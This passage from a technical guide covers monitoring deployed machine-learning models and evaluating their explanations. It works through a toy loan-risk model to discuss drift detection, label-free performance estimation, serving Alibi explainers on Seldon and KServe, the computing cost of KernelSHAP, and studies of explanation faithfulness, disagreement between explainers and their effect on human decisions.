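- The live data must not move into regions the model has never seen. A model trained only on young patients may give meaningless probabilities for older ones.
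- The sample must be large enough. On 100 cases, a model that guesses at random can score 65% by luck.

A model can lose its calibration when the mix of applicants changes, even if the real risk for each kind of applicant stays the same. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.30 to two kinds of applicant whose real risks are 0.20 and 0.40. If both kinds are equally common, 0.30 is right on average and the model passes the calibration check. If three quarters of new applicants are of the riskier kind, the correct average is 0.35, and CBPE will overestimate the model's performance.

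One remedy is *importance weighting*, which gives past labelled cases more weight if inputs like theirs have become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this and several related methods, and notes that researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about the source of the change. For example, a faulty data feed that coincides with a real change in customers violates most of these assumptions.

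Models that predict a number, such as a house price, give no confidence figure, so NannyML trains a second model on labelled reference data to predict the first model's absolute error. It then averages the predicted errors on live data to estimate the first model's average error there. This method too relies on past errors being a guide to new ones.

The best evidence for label-free estimation concerns PAPE, a newer method that adapts to the shift in the inputs. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) tested PAPE on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model built from US census data, and it beat the alternatives. The test was large, but it drew on one family of data and covered only yes/no models on tabular data under covariate shift. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since an earlier version (Białek,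 Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) lists three of its four authors as NannyML staff.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by NannyML researchers, is more cautious. In tests on synthetic data, which allowed exact control of the shift, averaging the model's confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

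Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions without removing them. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide an estimated fall in performance among the features that shifted. The engineers in Bhatt's study asked for something close to this when they asked to combine drift figures with feature influence. According to the 2024 paper, estimation without labels is feasible only under additional constraints.

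### Checking with a few labels

Detecting concept drift reliably requires labels, but not many. By labelling 400 randomly chosen recent cases, a team can estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within four percentage points, which would usually be enough to notice the fall to 72.5% in the table above.

A team can manage with fewer labels by choosing which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the served model does well on those, the drift is probably harmless. If it does badly, the overall damage may still be small, because these are the most unusual cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that tracks a gradual shift step by step, estimates the model's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate, and selects cases for labelling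 that will reduce the uncertainty.

This works well for images because an expert can label them right away. A lender has to wait for its labels, so its best early evidence is probably the share of newly accepted borrowers who miss their first few payments. Comparing that share with earlier years, separately for each of the three accepted groups, would reveal the change from 30% to 60% long before the loans ended.

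## Running explainers and detectors beside a live model

When a lender runs detectors and explainers beside a live model, the detectors need a copy of the data that passes through the model, and a black-box explainer can send the model far more requests than customers do.

### One request through Seldon's design

In 2020, Klaise and colleagues published a design for this that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. A loan application would pass through it as follows:

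1. The application goes to the model's *prediction endpoint*, the network address where other software requests predictions. The model returns a risk of 0.80 straight away.
2. A logging component sends a copy of the request and the response to a *broker*, which distributes messages to other software.
3. Rules called triggers pass the copy to the components that need it, such as an outlier detector and a drift detector.
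4. The detectors publish their results as new messages, which other components can store or turn into alerts.
5. If someone wants an explanation, they send the same application to a separate *explanation endpoint*. The explainer then sends altered versions of it to the prediction endpoint and computes an explanation from the answers.

The customer waits only for the prediction, so a slow detector doesn't delay the response. Each component can also run on as many machines as it needs, and a detector can shut down completely when there are no requests. But the outlier alert arrives after the model has returned its prediction, so a lender that wants to withhold predictions for outliers has to put the detector in front of the model and accept the delay.

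Explanations can still slow the service, because the explainer queries the model that customers are using. Klaise and colleagues suggest either having Kubernetes start more copies of the model when demand rises or having the explainer query a separate copy that serves no customers. The separate copy is safer for a busy service, and Seldon's *Explainability+* page still recommends it.

The Seldon Core platform also has an endpoint for labels. The lender could send each borrower's repayment record there once it is known, and the platform would recalculate the model's accuracy.

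### What current platforms can serve

In Seldon Core 2, the newer version of the platform, an explainer is a model with a few extra settings. Seldon's example configuration file gives the explainer's type, the location of its saved copy and the name of the model to query. The explainer runs on MLServer, Seldon's Python model server, which needs a separate PyPI package, *Alibi-Explain runtime for MLServer*, to run it. Detectors run as parts of a pipeline that works independently of live predictions.

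KServe, an open-source platform formerly called KFServing, can also run Alibi. KServe's *Anchors Tabular Explanation for Income Prediction* attaches an anchor explainer to a model that predicts income from census data. Seldon has since changed Alibi's licence, so a team should check that its KServe release still includes the explainer.

| Platform | Alibi methods in its documentation |
|---|---|
| Seldon Core 1 | Anchors for tables, text and images; KernelSHAP; integrated gradients; TreeSHAP |
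| Seldon's enterprise platform | Anchors for tables, text and images; KernelSHAP for tables |
| Seldon Core 2 | The types that MLServer's Alibi package supports, including anchors for tables |
| KServe | Anchors for tables, in the example above |

The first row comes from Seldon's *Model Explanations* page for Core 1, which also describes Core 1's MLServer route as experimental and limited to black-box explainers. The second row comes from the enterprise platform's page of the same name.

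Neither of Seldon's lists includes counterfactuals, although they are probably the most useful explanation for a refused applicant. To serve them, a lender must write a custom explainer or run Alibi in a service of its own. A team can therefore deploy far fewer than the library's thirteen methods with a configuration file.

### The cost of one explanation

For each explanation, KernelSHAP makes the model score a number of rows equal to the number of coalitions multiplied by the number of background rows. By default, the SHAP package uses 2n + 2,048 coalitions for n features, so a model with 20 features and 100 background rows has to score 2,088 × 100 = 208,800 rows. With ten features, there are only 1,022 coalitions apart from the empty and full ones, so the package can use them all and the result has no sampling error.

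Whether 208,800 rows per explanation is too many depends on how many explanations the service needs. If one copy of the model scores 10,000 rows a second, each explanation takes about 21 seconds. A lender that refuses 100 applicants a day could easily explain every refusal, using 35 minutes of computing. A service that answers 100 requests a second and explains 1% of them needs one explanation a second. That would take about 21 copies of the model, while its ordinary traffic uses 1% of one copy's capacity.

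The explainer also has to send the rows to the model. At eight bytes per value, 208,800 rows of 20 features take up 33 megabytes, and more if the service sends them as text. In a notebook, the explainer and the model share one machine's memory, so this transfer isn't needed.

There are several ways to reduce the cost:

| Change | Rows scored per explanation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use 10 background rows | 20,880 | Changes what the applicant is compared with |
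| Use 500 coalitions | 50,000 | More sampling error |
| Reuse a stored explanation | None | Works only for an identical input and the same model |
| Use TreeSHAP | None | Works only for tree models, and the explainer needs its own copy of the trees |

TreeSHAP is usually the best choice for a model made of trees. For a model with 500 trees, each six levels deep with 64 leaves, scoring 208,800 rows takes about 626 million yes/no tests. One TreeSHAP explanation takes about 1.2 million steps, by the formula given earlier (trees × leaves × depth²). The tests and steps are not identical operations, so these counts are only a rough guide to running time, but a difference of several hundred times is large enough to conclude that TreeSHAP is faster.

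*Precomputation* moves the work to a quieter time. The lender could explain each day's refusals overnight and store the results, so an applicant who asks gets an answer at once. This wastes some computing on people who never ask. Caching, or reusing stored explanations, helps only when inputs repeat. The credit model has only four possible inputs, so four stored explanations would cover everyone, but a model that uses exact incomes will rarely receive the same input twice. For monitoring, a team can explain a random sample of requests instead of all of them.

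Alibi can also spread a batch of KernelSHAP explanations across processor cores using Ray, a library for distributed computing. According to Alibi's *Getting Started*, the user installs an extra package and sets the number of cores. Ten cores could finish 100 explanations in about a tenth of the time, but the total work is the same and each explanation takes just as long. If all ten processes query one served model, that model becomes the bottleneck.

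Anchors are harder to plan for because their search times vary widely. A web request may time out before a slow search finishes, so the lender should queue anchor requests and deliver the results later.

A *learned approximation* does most of the computation in advance by training a second model to produce explanations directly. Alibi's counterfactual generator works this way. Training it takes about 12.8 million queries, as many as 61 KernelSHAP explanations in the example above, so it can soon save queries overall if the model being explained rarely changes.

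Another shortcut is to train a simpler model to copy the served one and explain the copy. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes how the European Central Bank did this with a model that finds errors in a database of financial securities. The original model had an AUROC of 0.816, a single decision tree trained to copy it reached 0.771, and a linear model reached 0.741. These figures measure how well each model found errors, not how often the copies agreed with the original. An explanation of the tree may therefore be wrong about the model the bank uses. Such an error would be a serious fault in a refusal notice.

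### From a notebook to a service

An explainer fitted in a notebook has to be saved and loaded on another machine before a service can use it, and it may not work there if the software is different. According to Seldon's *Model Explainers*, users of its older explainer server must create their explainers in Python 3.7, the version the server runs. MLServer removes this requirement. Seldon's *Model Explainer Open Inference Protocol Example* packs the Python environment with the saved explainer, which takes more storage but avoids most mismatches. In Seldon's *Model Explanations with Tabular Data*, the saved explainer's address includes "py38-0.9.4" so that anyone who deploys it can see which versions it needs.

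The format of the inputs can cause failures too. Alibi's black-box explainers send many rows at once, and the model must accept them in batches, according to a Wikimedia engineering task on using Alibi with KServe. A served model that takes one application at a time would need a wrapper and, for the KernelSHAP example, 208,800 separate calls. In the saved output of one of Seldon's published examples for Core 2, the explainer fails with an error while reading its input.

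Preprocessing causes a more basic problem. Applicants give a postcode and an occupation, but most models take only numbers, so the service converts these fields first. It might turn occupation into five yes/no columns, one for each category. An explainer attached directly to the model will treat these columns as five unrelated features. It will query the model about people with two occupations or none, and it may return an attribution for "occupation_3", which means nothing to an applicant.

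Attaching the explainer before the conversion solves this, because the explainer then alters the original fields. Core 2 allows this by letting an explainer refer to a whole pipeline instead of a single model. The conversion then has to run for every altered row, which adds computation. This approach also works only if the pipeline computes everything from the fields in the request. If the lender's service receives a customer number and looks up the payment record in a database, the explainer can alter only the customer number. In that case, the team should attach the explainer after the lookup but before the conversion to numbers.

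### Explanations after retraining

Retraining a model can change the explanation of a case even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose the lender retrains its credit model after applicants with only missed payments start to default 60% of the time, and the other three risks do not change. The applicant with both problems still has a risk of 0.80. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, the Shapley value for missed payments rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and the value for high debt falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

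Mougan and colleagues warn that such changes can make people distrust a system and may point to unfair decisions. In this example, the change is correct because missed payments have become a stronger sign of default, but the lender should still know about it before a customer notices.

The explainer can also become outdated when the model changes. A TreeSHAP explainer that still holds the old trees would keep returning 0.40 and 0.30. The usual check, that attributions add up to the difference between two predictions, would not reveal the error here, because the old and new attributions both add up to 0.70. The check would reveal the error for an applicant with only missed payments, where the old attributions add up to 0.20 and the new difference is 0.50. Teams should run this check on a fixed set of varied cases after every update.

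A black-box explainer has the opposite problem. In Core 2's example file, the explainer refers to the model only by the name "income", so it queries whatever model is running under that name. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March and replaces the model in April, and the applicant asks for reasons in May. The explainer would describe how the new model treats the application, although the old model made the decision. The lender can avoid this by computing the explanation at the time of the decision and storing it with the versions of the model, the explainer and the background data. Otherwise, it has to keep every old model able to run.

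Some parts of an explainer need refitting after the model is retrained. An anchor explainer needs new bins if the training data have changed, and KernelSHAP's background rows may no longer represent current applicants. A drift detector also needs new reference data, or it will keep reporting a change that the new model has already learned.

The European Central Bank's team also considered tracking each feature's average SHAP value over time. In a simulated test, the values for one feature dropped visibly when its distribution shifted. Mougan and colleagues note that such a drop can come from a change in the data or the model, and that a person has to find out which. Explaining the same fixed cases each time would help, because if their SHAP values stay the same while the live average moves, the data have changed.

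### Memory and private data

Some detectors learn from the requests they receive, so copies of the same detector can give different answers, unlike copies of a served model. Klaise and colleagues point out that such detectors can lose what they have learned, or end up in different states, when the platform starts extra copies.

If a drift detector tests every 1,000 requests and the platform splits traffic evenly among three copies, the service must receive 3,000 requests before each copy can run a test. A copy that restarts after collecting 900 requests loses them unless it has saved them elsewhere. Three copies of Alibi's Mahalanobis detector, which updates itself with each request, would gradually diverge and could give different results for the same request. The simplest solution is to run one copy of such a detector and save its state regularly, or to use a detector that does not change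 after fitting.

Payload logs can expose personal data because the broker's messages contain each applicant's income, debts and predicted risk, and a team may keep them for months to investigate alerts. A saved explainer can also include real customers' records as background data. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 practitioners, some of whom said that clients were reluctant to send data to an outside monitoring service and wanted to keep it on their own systems. This makes the monitoring software harder for the supplier to maintain.

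Naveed and colleagues found ten sources that raised privacy as a monitoring problem and six that addressed part of it, mostly through access controls and audit records. Detecting drift without exposing individual records remains an open problem. A lender can reduce the privacy risk by removing names and account numbers before logging, since no drift detector needs them. But it has to keep the model's full inputs for as long as an applicant may ask for an explanation, unless it has already stored the explanation.

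### Who acts on an alert

A detector in Alibi Detect returns a result, such as whether it found drift, and the team has to build the rest of the monitoring system. The 2025 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* lists no alerting, dashboards or log processing for Alibi Detect, while Evidently has alerting and dashboards. Teams often add Prometheus, which collects measurements, and Grafana, which displays them and sends alerts. Seldon's commercial platform connects to both.

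Naveed and colleagues found that software usually detects problems and sends alerts automatically, but that people do most of the work of setting up monitors and investigating problems. Of their 94 sources, 31 mentioned the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause, and 30 mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills. None described monitoring the whole system, from the incoming data to the business results. An alert about incomes may therefore reach a data scientist who cannot see the database where the fault began.

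The practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted fewer and clearer alerts. One described being woken at midnight by a drift alert and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad". Another, who had worked on an app that people used more at weekends, asked how a monitor could tell that pattern from a real problem. The context-aware test in the previous section is one answer, and a simpler one is to compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. The interviews are limited as evidence because two of the three researchers worked at Fiddler, the monitoring vendor, and they recruited people who were building monitoring tools or needed them. Researchers seem to have given alert fatigue little attention. In the 2025 review, only one of 136 studies aimed to prevent it.

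The interviewees also wanted the monitoring system to suggest retraining but leave the decision to people. This is sensible because drift can come from a data error. If another team changes a column from monthly to annual incomes, a drift detector will raise an alarm, and the right response is to correct the column. A system that retrains automatically would instead train a new model on a mixture of monthly and annual incomes, which the lender would then have to replace.

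It helps to decide in advance who receives each kind of alert. For the lender, a sensible division might be:

| Alert | Who receives it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual application | Loan officer | Whether the applicant or a clerk made a typing error |
| Sudden change in one column | Data engineer | Whether a data source changed its units or format |
| Gradual change in several columns | Data scientist | Accuracy on recent cases with known outcomes |
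| Explanations fail or do not add up | Platform engineer | Whether the explainer and model versions match |

Only the first two kinds are usually urgent. A gradual change can wait for a weekly review, which also gives the team time to collect labels. If the model has become less accurate, the lender can retrain it, return to an earlier version or temporarily send some groups of applicants to a loan officer.

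### Deployments with reported results

Few organisations have published what happened after they deployed such a system. About 13% of the studies in the 2025 review included an industry evaluation. Naveed and colleagues found only two user studies, and few sources measured how monitoring affected its users or the business. Vendors' figures are more common. Sentry, for example, claims its monitoring product helps customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues class this as a claim without formal evaluation.

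One of the better-documented cases is at the European Central Bank (ECB), although it did not use Alibi. ECB staff check data that commercial banks report to their supervisors. Mougan and colleagues describe a system that learns how the reported figures normally relate and flags values far from its predictions. The team removed relationships that existing rules already covered, ranked the rest by how well they predicted the data, and favoured those that involved few figures. In one user study, ECB experts used these relationships to write new checks, which the ECB put into use. In another, they took a few of the flagged values to the banks concerned, which led to some misreported data being corrected.

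The paper does not report how many errors the system found or how many alerts were false, so readers can't judge whether the system was worth its cost. The alerts were well designed, though, and gave much more information than a bare drift alarm. Each one showed the suspicious figure and a plausible range for it, so an expert could call the bank with a specific question. The bank's system for the securities database was similarly meant to identify the field most likely to be wrong and to list the most reliable suggestions first.

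## Testing whether explanations are correct and useful

A lender can check a predicted default against the borrower's repayment record, but there is no record of the true reasons for a model's output. Even complete knowledge of the model does not determine a single explanation. The four-row table shows everything the credit model does, yet the refused applicant's attributions can be 0.40 and 0.30 or 0.25 and 0.20, depending on the background data. Any test of an explanation therefore assumes a definition of a correct explanation.

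*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "correct". A correct explanation could name the features that cause an outcome in the world, or the features that influence the model's output. Faithfulness refers only to the second, so if a model relies on a meaningless column, a faithful explanation will name that column.

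Researchers have proposed more than 400 metrics for testing explanations, according to a review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common faithfulness tests remove or restore features in order of attribution. *Deletion* replaces features with a blank value one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is a good score. *Insertion* starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order. The output should then rise quickly if the ranking is right, so a large area is good. *For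 Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one area from the other to get a single score.

For the refused applicant, with "no problem" as the blank value, the risk changes as follows:

| Ranking under test | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.80 → 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.30 → 0.80 |
| High debt first | 0.80 → 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.20 → 0.80 |

The ranking that puts missed payments first scores better on both tests. The result reverses if the test fills blanks with values from background applicants, half of whom have missed payments and a fifth of whom have high debt. Removing missed payments then lowers the average risk to 0.50, and removing high debt lowers it to 0.40, so the ranking that puts debt first scores better. With the same background data, SHAP would also rank debt first, at 0.32 versus 0.22 for missed payments. An explainer can therefore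 score well just because it fills in blanks the same way as the test.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the value used to replace deleted pixels. The paper also proves that the best method can change with the replacement value even for a linear model. For example, if a model's score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 10, so b looks more important. But adding noise to a moves the score three times as much as adding the same noise to b, which makes a look more important.

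Insertion rankings were steadier, but the reason is worrying. The test starts from a blank picture, so about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the model's normal data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to raise the model's confidence along that sequence of images. The model may compute its normal prediction differently. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately absurd attribution, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

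One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features and measure how much accuracy it loses. This takes far more computing and tests a different model from the one in use. If missed payments and high debt always occur together, a model retrained without one can use the other, and its accuracy will not fall.

A team can still use deletion tests to compare two settings of one explainer if the replacement values suit the question. If a refusal notice compares applicants with those who only just passed, the test should replace deleted values with values from those who only just passed.

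### Stability and randomised models

A *stability* test checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give a common measure:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for input x. If two applications are 0.1 apart and their attributions are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 3. If the maximum ratio is low, the explainer is stable.

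An explainer can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. One that gives everyone the same attributions scores zero for instability, the best possible result. Instability can also be correct. If a model refuses applicants with debts above £12,000, the explanations for debts of £11,900 and £12,100 ought to differ sharply.

Running an explainer twice on the same input isolates its sampling error. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so they can return different attributions each time, even though the model and input haven't changed. If the top reason for refusing a loan changes between runs, the lender needs more samples before it sends the applicant a notice explaining the refusal.

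*Randomisation* tests check whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a neural network's weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. A related test retrains the model on shuffled labels. For the credit model, shuffling would remove any link between the features and default. The retrained model would predict about the same risk for everyone, so all attributions should fall to nearly zero.

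An explanation that barely changes when a random network replaces the trained one is of little use for debugging the model. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), this happened with guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two methods that highlight parts of an image. The result may be weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it seems, because in an ordinary photograph with one object, both networks may respond to the object's outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

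Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model. An explainer that reported every attribution with the wrong sign would pass too.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they know and check whether explainers recover them. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with a single kind of behaviour, and tested the explainers in Captum on 1,000 cases per network. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for three of the networks, where zero is a perfect score.

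| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel others | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

All four methods explained a simple weighted sum correctly, but most made errors when features interacted. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the wide gap between their results probably comes from poor estimation, such as too few samples, and not from Shapley values themselves.

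The tests also exposed a bug in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method. DeepLIFT should give no credit to features that cannot affect the predicted class, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 on this test because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Fixing the bug reduced the error to zero. Users would have had trouble noticing the bug in real data, where nobody knows the right attributions.

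Testing explanations against a known correct answer still requires a definition of feature importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on a formula with three features and defined a feature's importance as the change in output when that feature alone changes. They then scored explanations from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the correct answer. Plain gradients scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. Shapley values average a feature's effect over many combinations of features, so KernelSHAP may have scored lower because it measures importance differently.

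Some datasets can't distinguish between explanation methods that draw curves. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) leaves out a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns, once encoded, hold only two values, so any curve drawn for them is a straight line between two points.

A team can run a small test of this kind itself by giving KernelSHAP the credit model's four-row table as the prediction function and all four groups as background data. The attributions for the refused applicant should be 0.25 and 0.20, and any other result would suggest a faulty setting or software version. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the explainer will work well on a model with hundreds of features.

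### When explainers disagree

People who try several explainers on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they nearly always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about differences in the top features, their order and their signs, but not in the raw numbers, which they thought could not be compared.

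Six measures quantify these concerns. Suppose one explainer ranks an applicant's features as missed payments (raises risk), high debt (raises risk) and income (lowers risk). Another ranks them as missed payments, income and high debt, with all three raising risk.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
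| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

The first measure alone would suggest perfect agreement, although the explainers contradict each other about income.

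Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of a neural network's predictions. Sampling error in KernelSHAP didn't cause this, because COMPAS has only seven features and the software used every coalition of them. Disagreement was worse on German credit data, which has 20 features, and worse again on news text, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

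Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, while the second measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline. In the earlier example with the score 3a + b, a gradient correctly ranks a first, and a contribution relative to zero correctly ranks b first.

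Sarpong and Commey give this as a general explanation of disagreement. They cite a proof that no attribution method can have every property in a small set of reasonable ones. Users therefore have to choose among these properties, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. Attributions can also differ within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, describes how attributions change depending on how the software hides parts of the image.

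Practitioners rarely have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 people from universities and companies. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The study's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, represents 12 of the 14 people who said they had encountered such disagreements at work. The other two used a metric such as fidelity.

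*GRANITE* (2026) takes the more promising approach of looking for groups of inputs within which explanations agree. In the credit model, for example, high debt adds 0.10 to the risk for everyone with a clean payment record and 0.50 for everyone with missed payments. Only debt varies within each group, so there is no interaction for the methods to divide differently. An auditor could report the two figures separately instead of arguing about whether the average effect is 0.30.

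*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model itself so that explainers agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Two explainers that use the same unsuitable background data can give the same misleading answer. A developer can also build a model so that common explainers don't reveal what it relies on.

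*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. A lender that replaces a tree model with an equally accurate linear one may therefore start giving customers different reasons for the same refusals, even if the explainer works perfectly.

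### What the toolkits and libraries measure

Several toolkits collect these tests:

- Quantus has more than 30 metrics. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation (whether an image explanation falls on the right object), complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests, which check for stated mathematical properties. Quantus has no datasets of its own. Researchers still add to it, most recently with a measure from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025).
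- *OpenXAI* (2022) combines datasets, explainers, metrics and public leaderboards. Lee and colleagues point out that the true attributions in its synthetic data hold for the most accurate possible model and may not hold for an imperfect one.
- XAI-Units supplies the handwritten models described above.
- Afful (2025), in *ExplainBench*, tests SHAP, LIME and DiCE on three datasets common in fairness research. The metrics are fidelity, stability and the number of features in an explanation.

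The explanation libraries include much less. Captum has two metrics, one for faithfulness and one for sensitivity to small input changes. AIX360 has a faithfulness test that correlates attributions with the effect of removing each feature. Afful notes that Alibi, InterpretML and ELI5 enforce no consistent evaluation protocol. Alibi reports each anchor's precision, which directly checks the rule, but has no equivalent check for attributions. A team that uses Alibi's SHAP explainers has to add Quantus or write its own tests.

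This gap is probably one reason so many practitioners do not know how to check an explanation. A library could at least compute each explanation a few times and report how much the attributions vary.

### Experiments with people

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone make a decision. Krishna and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. People can be enthusiastic about an explanation they have misread, so asking whether they like it is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

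*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three fraud analysts at a large online retailer, where analysts review transactions that the model is unsure about. The analysts saw either the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which explains tree models. They were more accurate with a score and an explanation than with a score alone. But they were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone, so comparing explanations only with the score would have made them look more useful than they were.

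The experiment departed from the analysts' real work in two important ways. Half the transactions were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran it again with the same analysts and new transactions:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
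|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Transactions in each group | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Control explanations | None | Random and irrelevant ones |

If perfect decisions would have earned the retailer $10,000 and the analysts' decisions earned $9,000, the new measure is 10%. It gives more weight to mistakes on expensive orders and includes the cost of losing good customers. The random and irrelevant explanations tested whether analysts behave differently merely because an explanation is on the screen.

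Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the real explanations improved decisions more than the model's score did. This result is a better guide to practice than the first because the task was closer to the real one, but it does not prove that the explanations had no effect. With 500 transactions in each group and an accuracy of around 80%, a difference of less than about five percentage points could easily be chance. Revenue is even harder to measure because a few large orders can dominate it. The same three people also made all the decisions.

 

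In an earlier, more encouraging study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used past surgical records to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, no group saw the predictions without explanations, so the predictions may account for the whole improvement.

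A later study of the fraud task, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), suggests one reason why explanations may not help. A short list of reasons suits a fraudulent transaction better than a legitimate one. For fraudulent transactions, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter matched the features analysts considered important better than LIME did. For legitimate ones, all the methods matched poorly because analysts saw every feature as similarly important.

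Contradictory explanations can also confuse users. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes adding SHAP and LIME to a tool for cybersecurity analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tool classified Python files by whether they contained machine learning code, and the explainers highlighted the words that counted for or against that classification. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support while LIME marked the same word as strong opposition, which confused analysts. Some analysts also expected the explanations to retrain the model. The paper reports impressions from informal demonstrations and does not measure the analysts' decisions.

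Recent experiments mostly agree with the second fraud study. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. It cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that feature and rule explanations often gave no benefit beyond that of the prediction alone.

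Explanations can make people rely more on a model without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer overrules it five times correctly and five times wrongly, so the officer is also right about 80. If persuasive explanations stop the officer from overruling the model at all, the total is still 80, but the officer no longer catches the five model errors.

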